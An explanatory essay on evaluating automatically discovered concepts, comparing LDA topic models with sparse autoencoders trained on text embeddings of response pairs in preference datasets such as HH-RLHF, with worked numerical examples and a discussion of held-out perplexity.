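# Testing automatically discovered concepts in text datasets: lessons from topic-model evaluation

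## Topic models, text embeddings and sparse autoencoders

Topic models and sparse autoencoders are statistical methods for finding recurring themes in a large collection of texts without a predefined list. Topic models came into wide use after 2003, mostly on newspapers, scientific abstracts and other archives too big to read. Sparse autoencoders became popular around 2023 as a way to look inside language models. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems behave as people intend, now also run sparse autoencoders on the texts used to train those systems. Both methods produce a list of themes and a score for how strongly each theme is present in each text.

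HH-RLHF is a dataset of paired chatbot responses in which people marked the response they preferred. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) applied a method called WIMHF to it and reported that it contains the concept "expresses uncertainty/deflects instead of a direct answer". The paper puts the concept's prevalence at 23% and reports that, after an adjustment for length, a response with this trait wins about 14 percentage points less often. A developer who believes this might edit the training data. But the phrase came from a language model, which wrote it after reading a handful of response pairs that had high values in a column of numbers produced by a sparse autoencoder. What would show that the concept is real, so that people reading the responses would find it too, and a second run of the program would find it again? Topic-model researchers have been asking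 this about their own output for two decades.

### Topic models

The standard topic model is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which Blei, Ng and Jordan introduced in *Latent Dirichlet Allocation* (2003). A topic in LDA is a probability distribution over the vocabulary: every word gets a probability, and the probabilities add up to one. A document is a mixture of topics in some proportion. Take four very short documents, with words like "the" and "of" already removed:

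1. nurse ward nurse injury
2. goal referee goal goal
3. injury goal nurse referee
4. ward injury ward nurse

Suppose that LDA, set to find two topics, settles on the following (the numbers are for illustration).

| Topic | Word probabilities | Share of documents 1, 2, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A | nurse 0.4, ward 0.3, injury 0.3 | 0.9, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 |
| B | goal 0.6, referee 0.3, injury 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 |

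Behind the table is a story about how documents come into being, which statisticians call a generative process. For each document it runs:

1. Draw a length, $N$ words.
2. Draw the topic proportions $\theta$ from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of proportions that sum to one.
3. For each of the $N$ words, draw a topic according to $\theta$, then draw a word from that topic's distribution.

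If $\beta_{k,w}$ is the probability of word $w$ in topic $k$, each position in the document therefore holds $w$ with probability $\sum_k \theta_k \beta_{k,w}$. In document 3, the probability of "injury" is $0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.2$. Topic A contributes 0.15 of this, so the odds are three to one that an occurrence of "injury" in that document came from A. The same word can come from the hospital topic in one document and the football topic in another, which simply sorting documents into groups cannot express.

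People don't write documents the way this model describes, and the model ignores word order. It is useful because a computer can work backwards from the words to find the topics and proportions that make those words probable. Blei and colleagues showed that the exact calculation is intractable and used an approximation that improves step by step from a starting point. They warned that the starting point matters because the procedure can get stuck at poor solutions. The user has to choose the number of topics in advance.

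The user then usually sees two lists, one of the most probable words in each topic and one of the largest topics in each document (or of the documents in which a topic is largest). Blei and colleagues fitted 100 topics to 16,000 Associated Press news stories and printed the top words of four, under names they had added: "Arts", "Budgets", "Children" and "Education". The "Education" list begins with school, students, schools, education and teachers. Further down it includes Manigat and Namphy, the surnames of two Haitian presidents, and Haiti. A reader who sees the name first will probably overlook these three words, which might otherwise make them wonder whether this is one topic or two.

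They also applied the model to a story from outside the training set, about a $1.25 million gift from the Hearst Foundation to Lincoln Center, the Metropolitan Opera, the New York Philharmonic and the Juilliard School. Four topics accounted for most of the story, roughly as one would hope. But the model split the words of the name "William Randolph Hearst Foundation" between several topics, because it doesn't take into account which words are next to each other.

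### Text embeddings

Word counts are a poor starting point for a concept like "expresses uncertainty", because "I'm not sure" and "hard to say" mean much the same but share no words. Pipelines such as WIMHF therefore start from text embeddings, which are vectors of numbers that a trained model, the embedder, assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get nearby vectors. WIMHF uses the embedder text-embedding-3-small, which returns 1,536 numbers by default, according to OpenAI's developer guide *Vector embeddings*. OpenAI scales every vector to length 1 and recommends comparing vectors by cosine similarity, which at that length equals the dot product $x \cdot y$.

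In a vector of word counts, the 212th number might be how often "nurse" occurs. The 212th number of an embedding has no such meaning, and a little algebra shows why one should not expect it to. Let $Q$ be a rotation, so that $Q^\top Q$ is the identity matrix. Then

$$(Qx)\cdot(Qy) = x^\top Q^\top Q\, y = x \cdot y.$$

Rotating all the embeddings together leaves every comparison between texts unchanged, although each coordinate becomes a blend of the old ones. *Optimal Allocation of Embedding Dimensions under Finite-Sample Constraints* (2026) similarly proves that, in prediction models that learn their own embeddings, rotating the coordinates and adjusting the weights to match changes no prediction, so interpretation should not rest on individual coordinate values.

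By the measure defined in *Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* (2017), rotating a word embedding can make some dimensions more readable only by making others less readable. The paper gives each dimension a score, which is high when similar words have similar values on that dimension. If $W_i$ is the vector of word $i$, the score of dimension $k$ is $\sum_{i,j} W_{i,k} W_{j,k} (W_i \cdot W_j)$. The scores of all dimensions add up to $\sum_{i,j} (W_i \cdot W_j)^2$, which rotation doesn't change because it contains only dot products.

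Experiments also suggest that important concepts don't each have their own embedding dimension. Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2025), in *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, deleted a random half of the dimensions from the output of six embedders and lost less than 10% of performance on 26 retrieval and classification tasks. For one embedder, E5-large, removing any single one of 430 of its 1,024 dimensions slightly improved average classification performance. If each important concept had its own dimension, random deletion should have reduced performance much more, though averages over broad tasks could hide the loss of a few narrow concepts. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the usual view that each concept is spread over many dimensions and each dimension contributes to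 many concepts.

The individual dimensions of these embeddings can sometimes be interpreted. OpenAI trained its embedding models so that developers can cut numbers off the end of a vector and keep most of its usefulness. An arbitrary rotation would spoil that property, so the axes are not fully interchangeable. Movva and colleagues also had a language model describe the 32 raw dimensions with the highest variance, and about 13 of the descriptions passed their statistical check, on average over seven datasets. Sparse autoencoder features did better, with about 20 of 32 passing.

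### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for better directions than the axes. It is a small neural network that rebuilds each vector from a few items on a learned list, and the thought behind it, as Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, explain it, is that a whole dataset may span many concepts while any single text contains only a few. The version that keeps a fixed number of items goes back to *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013). In the form that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) gave it in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, an embedding $x$ of $d$ numbers passes through two steps:

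$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, z + b.$$

The encoder matrix $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ computes a score for each of $M$ features, after subtracting a learned offset $b$. TopK keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets the others to zero. The resulting values in $z$ are the activations, which measure how strongly each feature is present. Each column of the decoder matrix $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is one feature's direction in the embedding space. The decoder multiplies each active feature's direction by its activation and adds up the results to give the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training adjusts both matrices and the offset to reduce the reconstruction loss $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$, the squared distance between the original vector and its reconstruction, over the whole dataset.

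A small case by hand: embeddings of three numbers, four features, $k = 2$, no offset, and an encoder that uses the same directions as the decoder, so that each score is a dot product. The text to encode has the embedding $x = (0.2,\ 1.1,\ 0.1)$. (Its length is not 1; the numbers are there to make the arithmetic easy.)

| Feature | Direction | Score | Activation after TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
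| 2 | (−0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 0.10 | 0 |
| 4 | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.22 | 0 |

The reconstruction is $1.00 \times (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 0.50 \times (-0.8, 0.6, 0) = (0.2,\ 1.1,\ 0)$. Only the third coordinate is off, by 0.1, so the loss is 0.01. With $k = 1$, the second feature would drop out and the loss would rise to 0.26. The first coordinate of $x$ is only 0.2 because feature 1 adds 0.6 and feature 2 subtracts 0.4, so someone who read the embedding coordinate by coordinate would have missed both features.

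Instead of a TopK step, older SAEs add a penalty $\lambda \sum_j |z_j|$ to the loss, which pushes most activations to zero. Gao and colleagues prefer TopK partly because the penalty also shrinks activations that should stay large. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) introduced the variant that WIMHF uses, which keeps the $n \times k$ largest activations across a batch of $n$ texts, so that a complicated text can have more than $k$ active features and a simple one fewer. The number of features varies widely between SAEs. O'Neill and colleagues, who were among the first to train SAEs on text embeddings, focused mainly on SAEs with 3,072 to 9,216 features, 16 to 64 of them active at a time, for scientific abstracts.

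The better-known SAEs are trained on a language model's internal states rather than on text embeddings. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used one with 65,536 features that the company Goodfire had trained on Llama 3.3 70B. They ran other models' responses through Llama and compared which features were active. They found that Grok-4 clarifies ambiguous requests more often than nine other models. Their method has the same purpose as WIMHF, but its input is the model's internal state at each token (a word or piece of a word) instead of one vector for the whole text. Results about one kind of SAE may not hold for the other.

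How close is all this to topic modelling? Closer than the difference in machinery suggests. Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, rewrote LDA's generative story for embeddings. As before, one draws topic proportions $\theta$ for a document and then a topic for each of $N$ contributions. But a contribution is now a direction close to the topic's own direction, multiplied by a random strength, where LDA would have a word. The embedding is the sum of the contributions plus some noise. They then assumed that the contributions are many and tiny, that each topic's direction is fixed and that the strengths of different topics are independent. With suitable priors, the most probable explanation of an embedding $x$ is the list of non-negative activations $a$ that minimises

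$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\|x - Wa\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j a_j,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise and the columns of $W$ are the topic directions. This is the loss of the older, penalised SAE. A similar derivation, with a hard limit on the number of active topics, covers TopK.

The derivation of what an SAE optimises assumes that embeddings are sums of theme directions. Whether this holds for a given embedder is an empirical question. SAE features also come without word probabilities, so Girrbach and Akata had to learn a word list for each feature in a separate step before they could apply the usual topic scores. The learned components and the weights for each text have direct counterparts in topic models, so only the topic-model tests that need top words require some adapting.

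### Evaluating an unsupervised method

Both methods are unsupervised, meaning that they learn from texts without labels. One can check a spam filter against messages that people have marked as spam, but there is no gold-standard list of topics for checking a topic model's output, as Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues pointed out in *Reading Tea Leaves* (2009). There is no such list for the concepts in a preference dataset either, so if a run returns 32 features, nobody can look up how many are right or what is missing.

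An SAE can reach a low reconstruction loss without finding interesting structure in the embeddings. In an extreme case described by Gao and colleagues, an SAE with an unlimited number of features and $k = 1$ could give practically every possible embedding its own feature. It would reconstruct everything perfectly but be, in their words, "completely structure-less and uninteresting".

Peng and colleagues, who include Movva, the first author of the WIMHF paper, offer the best defence of SAEs. They accept that SAEs have lost to simple baselines at detecting concepts that a researcher can specify beforehand, and one of the evaluations they cite covered 113 classification tasks. They argue that SAEs are valuable for discovering concepts that nobody thought to specify. They may well be right, but this use is harder to evaluate, because researchers can't collect labels and count errors, as they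 would for a known concept, until the method has proposed a concept to label.

Blei and colleagues named their topics by looking at the top words. In a footnote to the word "topics", they wrote that "we make no epistemological claims regarding these latent variables" beyond their usefulness in representing probability distributions over words. For SAEs, a language model usually does the naming. Peng and colleagues use "feature" for the number that the network computes and "concept" for a characteristic that one can put into words, and they treat getting from one to the other as a separate challenge. So to say that HH-RLHF contains "expresses uncertainty/deflects instead of a direct answer" is to claim both that the feature picks out a real regularity in the responses and that this phrase describes it. The phrase could be wrong even if the feature is sound, or it could fit the five examples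 that the language model read and little else.

Topic-model researchers adopted their tests in roughly this order. They first relied on held-out likelihood, the probability that a fitted model gives to documents left out of the fitting. In 2009, researchers introduced intrusion tests, in which people try to spot the item that does not belong to a topic. Automatic coherence scores such as NPMI, which are based on how often a topic's words occur together, then replaced most human evaluation. Researchers lost confidence in those scores in the early 2020s and have since increasingly used language models as judges.

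## How concept features are learned from pairs of responses

Most topic-model tests take documents for granted, but WIMHF's features come from pairs of responses. A record in a preference dataset holds a prompt $p$, two candidate responses $r_A$ and $r_B$, and a label $y$, which is 1 if the annotator preferred $r_A$ and 0 if they preferred $r_B$. Developers train chatbots on such records to produce more of what people chose. Movva and colleagues write the probability of a record as a product,

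$$\Pr(p)\cdot\Pr(r_A, r_B \mid p)\cdot\Pr(y \mid r_A, r_B, p),$$

because somebody writes a prompt, then a chatbot (usually) writes the responses, and then somebody picks one.

WIMHF defines a measurable preference as a feature that varies between the two responses, whatever the annotators thought of it. If the two responses in every pair share an outlook, whether secular or traditional, the dataset can't show which outlook people prefer, however many labels it has. An expressed preference is a feature that also predicts the label. WIMHF looks for measurable preferences without the labels, which it uses only at the end.

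In an invented example, someone asks a chatbot how to stop a neighbour's dog from barking all night. Response A is "Talk to your neighbour first. If nothing changes, write down the times and report it to the council." Response B is "That sounds annoying. What kind of dog is it?" The annotator prefers A, so $y = 1$.

### Embedding and subtracting

WIMHF embeds both responses with text-embedding-3-small and subtracts one vector from the other. Suppose that embeddings had three numbers instead of 1,536, and that

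$$e_A = (0.8,\ 0.6,\ 0), \qquad e_B = (0,\ 0.6,\ 0.8), \qquad e_\Delta = e_A - e_B = (0.8,\ 0,\ -0.8).$$

The middle number has cancelled. Both responses react to a complaint about a dog, and what they have in common tends to drop out, which leaves what sets them apart. (A real embedding wouldn't keep the shared subject in one tidy coordinate, but subtraction works the same way in any direction.)

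The features are learned from the responses alone, without the prompt. Movva and colleagues tested whether adding the prompt helped embeddings predict the annotators' choices. They measured this by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The average AUC was 0.717 with the responses alone, 0.722 with the prompt added, and 0.726 with extra terms for the interaction of prompt and response. They suspect that the prompt's request can usually be inferred from the response. On HH-RLHF, though, the interaction terms raised the AUC from 0.647 to 0.674, so those annotators were probably reacting in part to how well the response fit the prompt. A feature learned from responses alone can distinguish refusals of harmless requests from refusals of dangerous ones only if the two kinds of refusal are worded differently.

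### Signed activations

Movva and colleagues then train a separate SAE on each dataset's difference vectors. Each SAE has $M = 32$ features, which is very few for an SAE, and $K = 4$ of them are active in an average pair. The 32 feature directions span at most a 32-dimensional subspace of a 1,536-dimensional space, and the SAE has to ignore whatever lies outside it. They found that responses to the same prompt differ in a small number of ways, and that adding more features mostly produced repeats.

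Training also uses a Matryoshka loss, named after the nested dolls. The SAE must reconstruct the difference once from all 32 features and once from the first eight alone, and training minimises the sum of the two losses. This pushes broad distinctions into the first eight features and finer ones into the rest.

Their other change concerns signs. An ordinary SAE sets negative scores to zero, which makes sense for a single text, where a theme is either absent or present to some degree. In a pair, however, A can have more of something than B, or less, or they can be level. Swapping the two responses turns $e_\Delta$ into $-e_\Delta$, so an SAE without negative activations needs one feature for "A asks a question" and another, pointing the opposite way, for "B asks a question". Movva and colleagues saw such duplicates appear in practice. They therefore let activations keep their sign: positive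 if the concept is stronger in A, negative if it is stronger in B. (For negative values to survive, the step that keeps the largest activations has to go by absolute value.)

Here is the barking-dog pair in an SAE with three features that keeps only one.

| Feature | Direction | Score for $e_\Delta$ | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | −1.12 | −1.12 |
| 2 | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.64 | 0 |
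| 3 | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The reconstruction is $-1.12 \times (-0.6,\ 0,\ 0.8) = (0.67,\ 0,\ -0.90)$, against a true difference of $(0.8,\ 0,\ -0.8)$. Feature 3 points along the coordinate that the two responses share, so its score is zero, even though it might represent something both responses contain plenty of, such as talk about animals.

A feature can be zero for a pair even when both responses express the concept. For example, a refusal feature doesn't distinguish two refusals from two helpful answers. The "prevalence" that WIMHF reports for each feature is the share of pairs in which its activation isn't zero, so it counts pairs whose responses differ in the concept, in either direction. Because $K = 4$ means that about four of the 32 features are active per pair on average, the average prevalence has to be about $4/32 = 12.5\%$, and it would double with $K = 8$. The 23% for "expresses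 uncertainty/deflects instead of a direct answer" in HH-RLHF is therefore high for a WIMHF feature, but it isn't the share of responses that express uncertainty.

### From a number to a phrase to an effect

Feature 1 is still only a direction, without a name. To name it, WIMHF samples five pairs from the top 5% of its values and prompts a language model (GPT-5, at a low reasoning setting) to describe what distinguishes response A from response B in all of them. Suppose that in each of the five pairs A asks a question while B gives advice. The model might then write "asks for clarification instead of giving advice". The barking-dog pair isn't among the five, but its activation of −1.12 can now be interpreted to mean that B, more than A, asks for clarification instead of giving advice, which happens to be correct.

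The instructions to the language model state that the two responses in every pair "differ along a single feature axis". This is an untested assumption, and it will probably lead the model to produce a single phrase even for a feature that mixes two things. The instructions also require a description from A's side, with a negation if necessary. This produces odd entries such as "doesn't discuss food or cooking", because the choice of which end of a signed feature is positive is arbitrary and some features come out backwards. WIMHF repeats the naming with five different samples and keeps the description with the highest fidelity (the correlation between the activations and a judge's labels). It drops the feature if even that description fails a significance test.

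Only now do the labels matter. For each surviving feature $j$, WIMHF fits a logistic regression,

$$\Pr(y = 1) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma x), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}},$$

where $z_j$ is the feature's activation and $x$ is the difference in word count. The barking-dog pair supplies one row of data: $z_1 = -1.12$, $x = 18 - 9 = 9$ and $y = 1$. (The authors rescale $z_j$ and $x$ first, to mean 0 and standard deviation 1.) If many rows look like this one, $\beta_1$ comes out negative, which means that people tend to reject the response that asks for clarification. Length is in the equation because it is a well-known preference in many of these datasets. Without the control, features that amount to "is long" turn up among the expressed preferences.

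Coefficients are hard to read, so the authors also report a change in win rate. They drop the pairs with $z_j = 0$, replace $z_j$ by $D = 1$ if it is positive and $D = 0$ if it is negative, refit, and average

$$\sigma(\alpha + \beta_j + \gamma x) - \sigma(\alpha + \gamma x)$$

over the pairs. Suppose that $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\beta_1 = -0.6$, and take two responses of equal length. If A is the one that asks for clarification, A wins with probability $\sigma(-0.3) = 43\%$. If B is the one that asks, A wins with probability $\sigma(0.3) = 57\%$. The reported effect would be about −15 points.

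An effect of −31 points is the difference between a response's win rate when it has the trait and its win rate when its rival does. Because the authors shuffled which response is called A, the two rates must lie at roughly equal distances from 50%. The response with the trait therefore wins about 34% or 35% of the time, not 19% (50 minus 31).

The regression describes a correlation, as the paper states. Each feature also gets its own regression, which controls only for length, so the same effect can be attributed to several features that tend to occur together.

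### What WIMHF found in seven datasets

The seven datasets differ a good deal in how their pairs came about.

| Dataset | Where the pairs come from | Features with an accepted description | Of these, features that predict the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Users vote between the answers of two chatbots | 22 | 7 |
| Community Alignment | One model, prompted for four answers with "diverse values" | 31 | 29 |
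| HH-RLHF | Sampled chatbot answers, compared for helpfulness and harmlessness | 24 | 15 |
| PRISM | Answers from 21 models, often on contentious topics | 23 | 13 |
| Reddit | Two comments on the same post, compared by upvotes | 25 | 12 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Pairs judged on several attributes, merged into one label | 16 | 7 |
| Tulu 3 mixture | Answers from the model in training and from other models | 19 | 15 |

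(The third column averages about 23, a little above the 20 or so in the same paper's comparison with raw embedding dimensions.)

Movva and colleagues removed questions with an objectively correct answer, such as those in mathematics and coding, because correctness might decide their labels and text embeddings are unlikely to encode it. They also removed non-English text and very long conversations. On Reddit, where there are no annotators, they kept a pair only if the winning comment had at least ten upvotes and at least twice as many as the losing comment.

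In LMArena, "refuses user's request" has the strongest effect, at −31 points. The pairs with the highest values for this feature contrast correct refusals of toxic requests with answers that complied. Avoiding sexual content has an effect of −14 points, which remained after controlling for refusals. Annotators showed the opposite preference in HH-RLHF, where engaging with violent or illegal requests has an effect of −14 points, and in PKU-SafeRLHF, where fulfilling a harmful request has an effect of −34 points. When developers pool such datasets for training, as they often do, the labels partly contradict each other.

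Comparing PRISM with Community Alignment requires no labels. Both projects gave people the same instruction, to start conversations guided by their values. In PRISM, the features mostly concern whether and how the chatbot engages, such as whether it gives information about abortion and whether it takes a side or stays neutral. In Community Alignment, they concern content, such as luxury, community ties or technology. The paper attributes this difference to sampling, since PRISM drew its answers independently from many models while Community Alignment asked one model for varied answers. A developer could learn how the responses in a new dataset differ before paying anyone to label it, which I think is the most attractive use of the method.

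Another result from Community Alignment shows how a correct description can still mislead. Responses that emphasise sustainability lose 34 points, and the examples suggest that this is because sustainability was irrelevant to the request. Someone asks for stylish outfits for a formal event, and one response opens with a plea to rent or buy second-hand. Someone else wants to build a first website, and a response discusses renewable-powered hosting. Indifference to the environment seems a less likely explanation, since 75% of the annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model (a model trained to predict which response people prefer) could still learn to penalise sustainability everywhere, even where it is relevant.

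Each dataset has its own SAE, so no feature in one is strictly the same as a feature in another. To compare datasets, the authors picked a dozen general feature descriptions and had a judge label 10,000 pairs per dataset for each description. Flippant jokes raised the predicted win rate on Reddit and LMArena and lowered it on HH-RLHF. The SAEs supplied only the descriptions, so these comparisons depend on how the judge interpreted them.

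### Relatives of the method

Movva and colleagues first posted WIMHF in October 2025, but most of its parts are older. O'Neill and colleagues had already used the same embedder on 272,000 astronomy abstracts and 153,000 machine-learning abstracts, representing each abstract as one vector without subtracting another. To describe each feature, they gave a model the five abstracts with the highest activations and some random abstracts in which the feature was inactive. They had no outcome to predict, and used the features to adjust searches by meaning. They also grouped the features into "families", in which a broad feature sits above several narrower ones.

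Movva, Peng and colleagues added an outcome to the analysis with HypotheSAEs, the method presented in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (2025). It takes single texts with a target variable, such as headlines and the clicks they received, and looks for features that predict the target. HypotheSAEs selects the predictive features first and describes only those, while WIMHF describes all features before using the labels. The selection step can use LASSO, a regression with a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero. The language model then describes each selected feature by comparing texts that activate it strongly with texts that don't activate it at all. According to Movva and colleagues, this produced about twice as many significant findings as recent methods built on language models, using a tenth to a hundredth of the computation. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based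 Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends the selection step so that researchers can hold other variables constant, much as WIMHF does with length.

Jiang and colleagues use an existing SAE for Llama 3.3 70B, their "reader model", rather than training their own. About 61,500 of its 65,536 features came with descriptions. For each feature, the method keeps the highest activation at any token of the text. A concept that appears in one sentence of a long response can therefore keep its full activation, whereas a single embedding of the response might obscure it. However, longer texts have more chances to activate any given feature. The descriptions also predate the dataset and can fit it badly, so Jiang and colleagues had the 200 features that differed most between their datasets described again before summarising them. In the training data of Tulu 3, they used this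 method to trace a learned quirk in which mathematics prompts in a particular format trigger the phrase "I hope it is correct".

In 2026 researchers applied both kinds of SAE to rollouts, the attempts a model makes while learning by trial and error. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied a model learning the negotiation game Diplomacy. They ran its rollouts through a different model with a ready-made SAE of 262,000 features, and correlated each feature with the training step to see which behaviours grew or faded. One pattern was a habit of adopting a Napoleonic persona with royal titles. Single features often weren't interesting, even with a correct description, so the researchers had a language model merge similar ones into "meta-features".

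Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026), in *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, stayed closer to WIMHF. They trained an SAE with 32 features, five of them active, on embeddings of single worked answers, mostly to mathematics problems. They added the negative of every embedding to the training data to make the features symmetric. In WIMHF a negated vector represents the same pair in the other order, but the negative of a single answer's embedding corresponds to no text. Shu and colleagues then compared answers that they estimated would help training with answers that they estimated would harm it. They describe several features of the harmful group as responding partly to mistakes, for example short, confident answers with elementary arithmetic errors. Movva and colleagues left mathematics out because they doubted that embeddings carry that information. GPT-5 read 15 answers per feature and may simply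 have noticed errors in them. Without testing the descriptions on other answers, one can't tell whether such a feature tracks errors or, say, brevity.

### The derivation from a topic model

If SAE features are topics in some exact sense, two decades of evidence about topics applies to them directly. Girrbach and Akata make the best case that they are with their continuous topic model, a version of LDA in which topics contribute directions instead of words. A maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, the statistical term for a kind of "most probable explanation", links this model to the penalised SAE, but one step in the derivation is weaker than the others.

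In a document with topic proportions $\theta$, the number of contributions from topic $k$ follows a Poisson distribution with mean $\rho\theta_k$. Each contribution has a positive strength drawn from a Gamma distribution with shape $r$ and rate $\lambda$. Every contribution points exactly in its topic's direction, so only topic $k$'s total strength $S_k$ remains unknown.

As the contributions become more numerous and weaker, with $\rho \to \infty$, $r \to 0$ and $\rho r$ approaching a constant $\kappa$, $S_k$ approaches a Gamma distribution with shape $\kappa\theta_k$. This follows because the sum of $n$ independent Gamma strengths with shape $r$ is Gamma with shape $nr$, and $n$ is about $\rho\theta_k$. The limit makes the embeddings vary smoothly. With only a few large contributions, they would cluster on a grid, which suits a squared-error loss poorly.

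With independent topics, the strengths add up to a total $s$, which follows a Gamma distribution with shape $\kappa$. If $\kappa$ is large, each topic's share of the total lies close to $\theta_k$. One can then write the embedding as

$$x = Wa + \varepsilon, \qquad a = s\theta,$$

where the columns of $W$ are the topic directions and $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$. This is an SAE decoder with activations $a$. With a Dirichlet prior on $\theta$ that has parameters $\eta_k$, the negative logarithm of the posterior probability is, up to a constant,

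$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\|x - Wa\|^2 + \lambda s + (1-\kappa)\log s + \sum_k (1-\eta_k)\log\theta_k.$$

When $\kappa = 1$ and every $\eta_k = 1$, both logarithmic terms vanish. The proportions sum to one, so $s = \sum_k a_k$, and the objective becomes the reconstruction loss plus the penalty $\lambda\sum_k a_k$.

$\kappa$ has to be large for the shares to match the proportions, but it has to equal 1 to give the plain penalty. With a large $\kappa$, the term $(1-\kappa)\log s$ stays in the loss and favours a larger total strength. Giving every activation its own exponential prior yields the penalty in a single line, but that prior no longer comes from an LDA-like generative model. So the result looks to me like a close similarity rather than an exact equivalence.

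In the version for TopK and BatchTopK, finding the best set of active topics would require searching through combinations of topics, so the encoder approximates it in one pass.

Does any of this cover differences between responses? Their derivation is about single documents, but if each response's embedding is a sum of topic directions, then

$$x_A - x_B = W(a_A - a_B) + \varepsilon_A - \varepsilon_B.$$

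The directions are the same as before and the activations now have signs, as WIMHF assumes. The penalty also carries over, because the difference $z$ of two independent exponential variables with rate $\lambda$ has density $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}e^{-\lambda|z|}$, whose negative logarithm is $\lambda|z|$ plus a constant. However, two responses to the same prompt are hardly independent. The derivation also doesn't cover WIMHF's Matryoshka loss, because Girrbach and Akata limit it to SAEs with independent features.

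### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

The parts line up as follows.

| LDA | SAE on text embeddings | WIMHF |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Decoder direction | Direction in which two responses differ |
| Topic's share of a document | Activation, divided by the total | Signed activation for a pair |
| Most probable words | Texts with the highest activations | Five pairs from the top 5% |
| Number of topics | Number of features $M$ | 32 |
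| Prior that favours few topics per document | Penalty $\lambda$ or limit $k$ | 4 active on average |

WIMHF has fewer features than most SAEs, so it is closer in size to a topic model. By contrast, Girrbach and Akata had to merge 3,072 SAE features into between 50 and 500 groups before comparing them with ordinary topics.

The third row obscures the biggest difference between LDA topics and decoder directions. An LDA topic is a distribution over words, so its top words show part of the topic itself, and anyone who doubts the topic's name can read further down the list. A decoder direction contains no words, and although one can look at texts that activate it, each text has many other properties, and five pairs may share one of them by accident. Girrbach and Akata fit a word list afterwards, but this doesn't solve the problem, because a poor list could come from a poor feature or a poor fit.

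WIMHF also places a pretrained model between the texts and the features. This embedder, trained on other data, determines what counts as similar before the SAE processes the texts. A difference that the embedder doesn't represent can't become a feature, and one that it exaggerates may become several. LDA uses only the word counts in the corpus, so one can ask which topic a particular "injury" in a particular document came from. Some recent topic models, including two of Girrbach and Akata's baselines, also work from embeddings, but most of the older evidence comes from models that use word counts.

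Finally, embeddings capture style. Girrbach and Akata list this as a limitation because sentiment, length and manner of writing may get mixed in with the themes. For WIMHF, capturing style is much of the purpose. Of the 24 accepted descriptions for HH-RLHF, only two plainly name a subject (children, and robots or aliens). Nearly all the others concern conduct or tone, such as asking "why" or leaving out advice. Features like these have few characteristic words, and some, such as "uses narrative prose, not lists", have none. The words they do have are often stop words, the very common words that topic modellers delete before fitting. "I can't do that", for example, consists almost entirely of stop words.

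The warnings about topic models that don't depend on words should also apply to SAEs. SAE training, like LDA fitting, improves step by step from a starting point, so a different starting point may lead to different features. The user still has to choose the number of features. A good fit doesn't show that a component means anything to people, and a name can lead people to overlook items that don't belong, as "Education" did with two Haitian presidents. If anything, that last risk is greater now, because a language model picks the name from five examples after being told that they have one thing in common. Researchers can reuse the corresponding tests with little change, by repeating the training, varying the number of features, and asking people who haven't seen the name.

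The results of those tests may not carry over to signed features of style, so they need to be measured again. Topic modellers measured how closely automatic scores track human judgement on lists of words, usually about news or encyclopedia subjects. Those measurements are weak evidence of whether a judge can spot the odd one out among five pairs of chatbot responses that differ in tone. Similarly, a stable set of topics in word counts does not imply a stable set of directions in the output of one company's embedder.

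## Intrusion tests and held-out prediction

Researchers first judged topic models by how well they predict. A topic model gives a probability to any document, so one can hide some of the documents, fit the model to the rest and see how probable it makes the hidden ones. This is held-out likelihood. Blei and colleagues held out 10% of each of two collections and reported the result as perplexity,

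$$\exp\left(-\frac{\sum_d \log p(w_d)}{\sum_d N_d}\right),$$

where $w_d$ stands for the words of held-out document $d$ and $N_d$ for its length. Blei and Lafferty (2007), in *A correlated topic model of Science*, describe perplexity as the effective number of equally likely words, so lower is better.

The four-document example has a hospital topic, a football topic and a vocabulary of five words. If a fifth document reads "nurse injury ward" and the model gives it a 0.9 share of topic A and a 0.1 share of topic B, the three words have probabilities 0.36, 0.28 and 0.27, and the perplexity is $(0.36 \times 0.28 \times 0.27)^{-1/3} \approx 3.3$. Guessing evenly among the five words would give a perplexity of 5.

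### Why held-out likelihood seemed enough

Held-out perplexity needs no labels or human readers, and it revealed a failure that someone reading the topics' top words would probably have missed. The mixture of unigrams, an alternative to LDA, gives each document a single topic. On the Associated Press stories, its uncorrected perplexity rose from about 22,000 with two topics to more than $10^{106}$ with 50. With so many narrow topics, a new story will probably contain a word that its topic has never produced, and one such word is enough to make the perplexity enormous.

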